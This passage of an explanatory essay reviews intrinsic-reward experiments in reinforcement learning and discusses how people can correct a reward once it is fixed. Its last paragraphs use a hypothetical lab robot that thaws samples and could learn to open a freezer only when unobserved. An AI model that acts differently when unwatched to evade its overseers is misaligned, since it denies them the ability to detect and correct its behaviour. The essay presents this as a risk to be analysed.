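Mirolli and colleagues compared this robot with one that received only the food reward and another whose rewards for looking and touching never faded. They then added a distractor, an object that the robot could see but not touch, and rewarded looking at it just as they rewarded looking at food. The table shows the approximate share of test trials in which the robot ate the food after 500,000 training trials, averaged over ten runs.

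| Rewards | Without distractor | With distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Food only | under 20% | 15% |
| Food, plus permanent rewards for looking and touching | 80% | 10% |
| Food, plus temporary rewards for looking and touching | 90% | 85% |

With permanent rewards, the robot learned only to look at the distractor. With temporary rewards, it also looked at the distractor first, but the reward for this soon faded and it learned to look at the food. It kept looking at food after that reward had also gone, because looking led to touching and then to eating.

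The designers gave the robot a lot of help by choosing which events the predictors would track and making the predictors learn slowly, so that the rewards would not vanish before the robot had mastered each skill. An event that stayed unpredictable would be rewarded forever, a flaw that Schmidhuber's first design also had. Mirolli and colleagues suggest that a separate signal for progress in learning skills might solve this, but their robot doesn't have one. All three robots also received the food reward, so the experiment shows that temporary rewards can lead a robot to a permanent one, not that they can replace it.

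### What a new picture is worth

In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, Wittmann, Daw and colleagues (2008) measured how much money novelty was worth to people. Fifteen adults in a brain scanner repeatedly chose one of four landscape pictures. Choosing a picture gave a chance of winning £1 that was fixed for that picture, and after about 20 trials another picture replaced it. The participants had seen half of the pictures eight times beforehand, without learning anything about their payoffs. New and familiar pictures paid equally well on average, and their payoffs were equally uncertain.

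The researchers fitted a learning model to the choices, with separate starting values for new and familiar pictures. New pictures started at 41 pence and familiar ones at 37, so novelty was worth about 4 pence. This bonus varied widely between people, from −17% to +53% of the value of a familiar picture.

Activity in the striatum followed both the ordinary prediction error and the part of the error that came from the novelty bonus. The response to the novelty part was stronger in people whose choices showed a larger bonus. But this kind of scan measures blood flow, so it can't identify dopamine as the source or show that the activity caused the choices. The model also treats novelty as a high starting value that ordinary learning then corrects, which makes it closer to a shaping bonus than to a reward people keep collecting.

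### Exploring when it doesn't pay

Novelty has more chances to mislead people in a longer task. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) had people click through an unknown network of 61 images. Three of the images were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and people had to reach any goal five times.

Six images formed the route to the goals. At most of them, one choice led forward, one led into a trap and one did nothing. At the fourth image, the third choice led to a set of 50 images instead of doing nothing. There, two of the three actions showed another of the 50 at random, and one always led back to the route. This set worked like a television with a remote control, offering many new images but no goals.

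The researchers made two of the goals almost impossible to reach, so each participant found the same one every time, though its value varied between participants. Of the 57 people in the analysis, 21 found the 2-franc goal, 19 the 3-franc goal and 17 the 4-franc goal.

People who had found only 2 francs had a good reason to keep looking, and they searched longest. But they returned to the random images just as much in later rounds, although they could in principle have learned that there was little to find there. Some people who had already found 4 francs also kept exploring the random images, with no prospect of earning more. Poor memory doesn't seem to explain this, since 30 of the 57 participants could draw the whole route correctly afterwards, and at least 75% drew any given link.

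Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted four versions of a learning model to the choices. Three each added a reward for novelty, surprise or information gain, and the fourth had no such reward. The novelty version best fit most participants' choices. By the last round, it predicted more than 60% of individual choices, compared with 33% by chance. An ideal learner that seeks information gain would have stopped seeking out the random images.

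The novelty model has about 30 parameters, and its developers describe it as a summary of behaviour that may not match how people think. Participants also lost nothing but time by making extra clicks. However, the analysis left out four people who took more than three times their group's average number of actions, on the assumption that they weren't paying attention. Three of them were in the 4-franc group. If they were exploring, the results understate how far novelty can draw people away from a known reward.

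### Similarity in the mouse brain

In that task every image was clearly different from the others, so counting visits was enough to measure novelty. Becker, Modirshanechi and Gerstner (2026), in *Representational similarity modulates neural and behavioral signatures of novelty*, ask what happens when stimuli resemble one another. Their model replaces separate counts with overlapping categories:

novelty(s) = −log Σⱼ wⱼkⱼ(s)

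Here kⱼ(s) is how well stimulus s fits category j, and the weight wⱼ reflects how often the animal has recently seen things in that category.

Suppose the stimuli are striped patterns at different angles, with categories centred on 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. A mouse has mostly seen 45° patterns, so that category has a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. A pattern at 60° fits the 45° category by two-thirds and the 90° category by one-third, so its weighted sum is 0.5 and its novelty is 0.69. Novelty is 0.36 for the familiar 45° pattern and 2.30 for one at 135°. With a simple count, the 60° pattern would have to be classed as either identical to the familiar one or completely new.

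Becker and colleagues tested the model on existing recordings from the visual cortex of five mice that had watched a repeating sequence of images before a new one appeared. The response to the new image grew with the number of repetitions and shrank when the sequence contained more images. The similarity model reproduced both effects better than counting did, including on data it had not been fitted to. A longer sequence shares more features with the new image, which makes that image seem less new.

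The other test used mice exploring a branching maze before they had found any reward. The best model combined a count for each place with a broader measure that treated two neighbouring dead ends and the fork between them as one area. All the models compared were built to seek novelty, so the result concerns how mice measure novelty and doesn't establish that it drives them. Engineers determine what counts as similar by choosing features, and the result suggests that in mice the visual system and the brain's map of space may determine this.

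### A simulated zebrafish

Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, tried to reproduce an animal's behaviour with a self-generated reward. In the original experiment, researchers held a young zebrafish's head still and showed it stripes that moved as if a current were carrying the fish backwards. Swimming had no effect on the stripes. The fish struggled, gave up for a while, then tried again.

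The simulated fish has a camera, a jointed body and two models that predict what it will sense next. It learns one in a natural setting, where swimming works, and the researchers then freeze that model. It learns the other in the experiment. The mismatch ε measures how far their predictions differ, and the reward is

r = |ε̂ − ε|

where ε̂ is a running average of the mismatch. Swimming creates a mismatch, because the old model predicts movement and the new one doesn't. If ε jumps from 0 to 1 while the average is still 0, the reward is 1. As the average catches up, the reward fades. If the fish stops swimming when the average has reached 0.9, ε drops to 0 and the reward is 0.9. Either change pays, so the fish alternates. (The paper's formula for the average, with its stated setting of 0.99, would make it catch up almost at once, so the weights are probably the wrong way round.)

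Simulated fish with this reward learned to switch between swimming and resting, as real fish do. Those with rewards based on prediction error, random network distillation, disagreement between predictors or learning progress ended up swimming all the time or not at all.

Keller and colleagues also matched each recorded brain cell to the most similar unit in the simulated fish's network. The match was almost as good as one between two real fish. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two patterns account for nearly all the brain activity during this behaviour. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)*, Hadi's account of a talk by Keller, reports that the agent rewarded for prediction error didn't behave like a fish but still predicted about 60% of the variation in brain activity.

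Part of the training used external reward. To build the frozen model, the researchers rewarded the simulated fish for holding its position against a current and then resting. In the experiment, they also penalized strong movements. They chose the absolute value in the formula because it encourages switching, so the alternation is partly due to the design. In the talk, Keller said the frozen model could stand for whatever development or evolution provides. Carnegie Mellon University's *What a virtual zebrafish can teach us about autonomous AI* quotes him as saying that animal intelligence "is built on top of lots of biological priors".

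### Novelty alongside hunger and fear

Animals sometimes avoid novelty. Wittmann and colleagues note that rats avoid unfamiliar food, presumably because it could make them ill, and that electric shocks can make animals avoid new things more generally. A warehouse robot rewarded only for novelty would have nothing to make it avoid new things.

Rats worked to switch on a light, which is good evidence that an internal response to a neutral event can drive learning. But the rats also felt hunger and pain and had brains shaped by evolution, and the people who sought out new images were hoping for money. None of these experiments shows what an animal would learn if novelty were its only reward, and it is hard to see how an experiment on a living animal could.

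## What the designer or evolution has already put in

An animal's hunger, fear and capacity for curiosity are largely in place before it learns anything. Every reward is computed inside the agent, so Singh and colleagues judge a reward function by how well agents that learn from it score on an outside measure of fitness.

### Selecting a reward by its results

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, separate the reward an agent learns from, r, from the fitness function F that scores its whole life. F might count the food the agent has eaten, and the agent doesn't need to know the score. The best reward function is

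r* = arg maxᵣ E[F(h)]

Here h is the full history of an agent that learns from r, and E is the average over the environments it might be born into. The score comes from survival and reproduction in nature, and from the designer's calculation in a simulation.

In one experiment, the agent lived for 10,000 steps on a three-by-three grid whose rows were dead-end corridors. There was a worm at the end of one corridor, which the agent could detect only from the same square. When the agent ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness was the number of worms eaten. The reward was

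r = β₁ × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. The second term is a kind of novelty that recovers with time, as in Stanley's equation. The program searched for the best pair of weights, and the table gives averages over 200 simulated lives.

| Reward | β₁ (eating) | β₂ (recency) | Worms eaten |
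|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random actions) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating did far worse than chance. It planned with a model that ignored the agent's history, so it expected worms where it had found them before and got stuck. The best reward function gave the agent 0.147 for eating a worm and 0.94 for an action it hadn't taken in that place for 20 steps. These weights seem designed to make the agent wander, which is how it found the worms. It still needed the small reward for eating because, as Singh and colleagues point out, it would otherwise have eaten a worm only by chance.

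In another of their experiments, boxes contained food only during the second half of the agent's 20,000-step life. The search tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave −0.01 when the agent was hungry and a box was half open, and −0.05 at other hungry moments. Opening boxes therefore reduced the penalty for being hungry, and the agent practised it for 10,000 steps before food appeared. When it did, the agent could already eat at nearly its full rate. Nothing in the agent's experience had indicated that boxes would later contain food, but the search had selected the reward function by scoring complete lives, including the half with food.

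Selection may have to tune a reward function precisely. In the 2009 experiments, a thirsty agent couldn't eat until it drank. The best reward functions penalized thirst, but only penalties within a narrow range worked better than no penalty. If the reward for not being thirsty was too large, the agent didn't eat often enough.

In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), simulated agents inherit mutated copies of their parents' reward functions, use them to learn, and die of hunger or old age. Nobody has to rank the agents centrally, but the researchers still wrote the rules of this world, and those rules determine which reward functions survive.

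### Why the best reward can differ from the goal

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that rewarding an agent for something besides eating can help it get more food because the agent's abilities are limited. They returned to the three corridors, made the worm visible, and varied how many steps ahead the agent could plan. An agent that planned eight steps ahead could find a route to the worm from anywhere, and no reward did better than rewarding it only for eating. An agent that couldn't plan at all acted at random whatever its reward. Between these extremes, the recency term helped, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning.

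In another test with longer lives and the worm hidden again, the best reward yielded about 75 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 6 for random actions and 115 for an agent that remembered which corridors it had already checked. The recency term therefore partly made up for the agent's lack of memory.

A shaping reward based on a fixed potential could not have done this, because it leaves the best policy unchanged. With this agent's faulty model, the best policy for eating got stuck, so the agent needed a lasting reason to explore.

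This is a good argument for using self-generated reward as a support. It also suggests that the benefit will shrink as learners get better at planning and remembering, at least when someone has already specified the goal.

### Rewards that make the agent hard to satisfy

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used the same kind of search to ask why people get used to good fortune and compare themselves with others. Their agents learned from

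f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

where r is the task's own reward, Q is the agent's current value estimate for the action it took, and ρ is an aspiration level. The second term represents habituation, since a reward counts for less when the agent expects more. The third represents comparison. People might get their aspirations from peers, parents or culture, but here the designer set ρ and the agents never observed anyone else.

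The agents searched a small grid for food and earned a reward of 1 for each step they spent at it. Some squares contained poison, and others were hard to leave. The table shows the average total of r for each type of reward, using the best settings found.

| Environment | Food reward only | Habituation only | Comparison only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put and the agent can remain there | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
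| The agent is moved to a random square after eating | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparison on its own just subtracts a constant from every reward. In an endless task this doesn't change which policy is best, so the gain must come from faster learning. With ρ = 0.95, every visit to an empty square gives −0.95. Squares the agent hasn't tried still have a value of about 0, so they look better. High initial estimates have a similar effect, but Dubey and colleagues report that these estimates don't account for all the benefit.

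Habituation helped most when the food moved. Suppose each weight in use is 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. An agent trained on the food reward alone learns to value the food square at 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. With comparison alone, the value is 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5. With both comparison and habituation, it settles at only 1.04, because the habituation term subtracts the agent's current estimate of that value. When the food disappears, the food-reward agent stays a long time before its estimate falls, while the agent with habituation soon leaves.

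On a larger grid with rarer food, agents with comparison alone sometimes began to avoid the food. In a simplified version, eating sent the agent back to the start, whose value had dropped a little with each visit. Lowering the aspiration level by a tenth halfway through life raised the average total from 132 to 145.

Comparison can also make the agent less happy. Dubey and colleagues treat f as a rough measure of the agent's momentary happiness, while acknowledging that this is very simple. In one test, the agent repeatedly chose among ten options with nearly equal rewards. Comparison made no real difference to its total reward (4,786 with it and 4,792 without) but made it less happy throughout. In another test, the rewards drifted constantly. The most successful agent started with an aspiration level of 1.5 and raised it by 0.005 on every step. It collected 34,609, compared with 32,220 for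 an agent without comparison, but its happiness kept falling. On this account, dissatisfaction may persist because it is useful for something other than the happiness of whoever feels it.

The simulations show that such rewards can be useful, but not that human evolution selected them for this reason. A standard method that adds a bonus for uncertain options also did better than comparison when ten clearly different payoffs stayed fixed. All three terms contain the external reward r, so it was present throughout.

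### Set points and fixed costs

Bodily needs are another way to build in a direction. Barto describes the psychologist Clark Hull's theory from the 1940s, in which behaviour is rewarding when it reduces a need such as hunger. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) turned this idea into a formula. The drive D measures how far the body's variables are from their set points. The reward is the fall in the drive, D(before) − D(after), as it was for the agent with four artificial needs.

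In a simple version with one variable, the drive D is the squared distance from the set point. Suppose an animal's energy has a set point of 10 and a meal adds 3. If its energy is 4, the meal reduces the drive from 36 to 9 and gives a reward of 27. If its energy is already 9, the same meal takes it to 12, so the drive rises from 1 to 4 and the reward is −3.

This resembles the rewards for rising value that cancelled along every route. The cancellation is incomplete here because the formula doesn't discount the drive after the action. If γ is the discount factor and Dₜ is the drive at step t, the discounted total is

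D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal therefore does best by keeping its future drives low. With γ = 0.9, removing a drive of 36 immediately is worth 36, while removing it one step later is worth 32.4.

The set points determine what the animal learns to seek or avoid. If the set point for energy were 2 instead of 10, the same learning process would teach the animal to avoid most meals. Needs also leave some behaviour unexplained. Barto cites experiments in which hungry rats preferred exploring an unfamiliar space to eating, and others in which rats crossed an electrified grid to explore. Adding a "curiosity drive" to the list of needs is awkward, as the psychologist Robert White argued in 1959, because exploration has no clear end point comparable to a full stomach, and an exploring animal often seeks more stimulation instead of less.

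*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes a similar division for machines, though it reports no experiments. The agent has a fixed internal cost, which works like a reward with the sign reversed. The designer might include costs for low energy or damage, and others that encourage curiosity. A critic learns to forecast future cost, and the agent uses a model of the world to find actions with a low forecast. For example, if a robot incurs a cost whenever its battery is below 20%, the critic can learn to forecast a high cost for driving away from the dock at 25%. Learning can make the critic's forecasts very accurate, but it doesn't change what the cost measures.

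### A checklist for outside information

The same question applies to any system that supposedly rewards itself. Suppose the hallway robot gets the count-based novelty reward, 1/√N(s), but no reward for reaching the dock. The table lists where outside information could enter, with typical answers for this robot.

| Part of the system | What to ask | Hallway robot |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Who decided what the learner can detect? | The engineer supplies its exact position on a floor plan |
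| Features | Which differences count as new? | Each square metre is a separate place |
| Sign of each term | What would the opposite sign teach? | Rarely visited places give more reward |
| Resets | What ends a run, and where does the next one start? | A technician carries it to the hallway when its battery is flat |
| Pretraining data | What did people write, select or label beforehand? | None, unless a camera network replaces the floor plan |
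| Stopping rule | Why did training end when it did? | The engineer stopped after the robot found the dock |
| Choice of settings | Which results decided them? | The engineer kept the discount factor that led to the dock soonest |

The last two rows depend directly on the dock, even though it doesn't appear in the reward formula. Fixing both in advance, as in a proper hidden-reward test, would remove that dependence. The engineer could also check for it by moving the dock. If the robot then takes much longer to find the dock, the settings were probably fitted to the old position.

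The choice of features can have just as much influence. Suppose the hallway covers 20 square metres and the dock's alcove covers one. If each square metre counts as a place, first visits give a total reward of 20 in the hallway and 1 in the alcove. If each room counts as one place, they give 1 in each. Switching from square metres to rooms makes the alcove 20 times as attractive relative to the hallway, even though the engineer never refers to the dock.

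If the reward had the opposite sign, the robot would lose 1 on its first visit to a place and only 0.1 on its hundredth, so it would learn to stay where it had already been. The program would run just as well, as OHIRL did when Li reversed the sign of its evaluator.

Curiosity is associated with rewarding an agent for its model's errors, but penalizing those errors sometimes works better. Sorg and colleagues tested an agent in a grid with a dark room in the middle, where it couldn't tell two squares apart, so its model could never predict movement there correctly. One term in the reward measured how wrong the model had recently been, while largely ignoring ordinary randomness. The search gave this term a weight of −0.963, so the agent lost reward for entering places it modelled badly, whereas Schmidhuber's first curious agent gained reward for entering such places. A small positive weight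 of 0.047 on unfamiliar actions gave Sorg's agent enough incentive to build its model.

The pretraining row would matter most for a language model trained on its own confidence, because human-written text first links confidence to correctness. A phrase such as "without expert input" also needs checking. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) uses it for an agent that designs its own reward signals as it learns, but the method is meant for tasks where external rewards are rare, so those rewards still define success.

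The checklist only identifies possible sources of information. To measure how much each one matters, the engineer has to change one entry at a time and see how much the hidden score changes.

### One reward for many tasks

A defender of self-generated reward can accept every entry in the checklist, because a robot trained on external feedback also has sensors, features and settings that somebody chose. The practical question is whether people have to keep judging the robot's behaviour after making those choices. If a few well-chosen numbers can guide learning in thousands of buildings, choosing them takes far less work than labelling every attempt in every building.

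Singh and colleagues argue that evolution puts what is common to all environments into the reward and leaves the rest to learning. In their box experiment, the reward encouraged opening boxes, and each agent learned where its own boxes were. Barto makes the related argument that a learner practising general control of its surroundings acquires reusable skills, which it can later combine to solve problems nobody had in mind. He compares this with basic research, which often has great practical value that the researchers weren't aiming for.

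Sorg and colleagues provide some direct evidence. Besides the dark room, they built a grid with a fan that usually blew the agent back when it took the short route to the worm. They selected a reward for each grid and tested each one in both. They also tried a rounded version with weights of 0.25 for eating, −1 for model error and 0.05 for unfamiliar actions. The table shows worms eaten per 1,000 steps.

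| Reward | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 13.8 | 33.5 |
| Selected for the dark room | 89.5 | 78.2 |
| Selected for the fan | 89.6 | 80.6 |
| Rounded | 89.6 | 80.1 |
| Estimated best possible | 90.3 | 82.6 |

A reward selected in one grid worked almost as well in the other, and rounding the weights made little difference. The agents got close to the best possible score without further adjustment to their reward.

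The two grids were fairly similar, though. In both, the agent had to avoid one place that it modelled badly and take the long way round. Sorg and colleagues call the result small and preliminary. More importantly, every successful reward in the table includes a term that rewards eating. The terms for model error and unfamiliar actions could be general because the eating term specified the goal. If a robot's future jobs were unknown, the designer would have to leave out the goal term, and the remaining terms would prepare the robot for a job without specifying which one.

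The defence is therefore strongest when the same things stay useful everywhere, such as knowing how to move or where obstacles are. It is weaker when success depends on what a particular person wants, because two people in the same building may want opposite things.

### When no later correction reaches the reward

Choosing a reward only once also means choosing it before anyone has seen what it leads to. Suppose a laboratory robot is rewarded for surprise and discovers that a freezer's contents change every day. It starts opening the freezer, and the samples thaw. A person can tell it to stop, but its reward has no term for what people say. SAIL's reward did have such a term, and five signals from its trainers were enough to change where SAIL looked.

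The people in the laboratory can still lock the freezer, switch the robot off or edit what it has learned. But an edit may not last if the reward stays the same. Suppose each visit to the freezer gives a reward of 1, the critic corrects a tenth of each error, and future value is ignored. If an engineer resets the freezer's value estimate to 0, the estimate will rise to 0.65 after ten more visits. The engineer would have to repeat the edit indefinitely or change the reward.

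A fixed reward can also become unsuitable when the world changes. In the test with drifting payoffs, Dubey and colleagues found that agents with the best fixed aspiration level their search could find earned 30,880, less than agents with no comparison. In nature, selection corrects innate rewards only between generations, through the deaths of animals whose rewards no longer suit their surroundings. People who oversee a robot would usually want to correct its reward sooner.

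Without corrections, a robot's overseers would lose information as well as control. Each correction shows where the robot's reward differs from what the person correcting it wants. A robot that is never corrected leaves no such record, and its own reward may stay high while it ruins the samples. The overseers then have to find the problem by watching the robot or inspecting the results.

One reason to accept some of this loss is to keep the agent's behaviour from drifting in a bad direction, which is why LeCun wants the internal cost to be unchangeable, by learning or from outside. If people can change a reward, an intruder might be able to change it too, and so might the agent. But a fixed reward preserves any mistake the designer made. A reasonable compromise is to keep the reward out of the learner's reach while letting a few authorised people revise it.

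*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that automatically revises the reward function during the agent's life, using the agent's experience. The revisions are meant to serve the designer's goals, so the method needs some measure of those goals while the agent is running. That measure is external feedback, even if the agent never learns from it directly.

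Adding a person's approval to the reward only partly solves the problem, because the robot also learns when to expect approval and disapproval. If it loses reward only when someone sees it open the freezer, it may learn to open the freezer at night, when nobody is watching.
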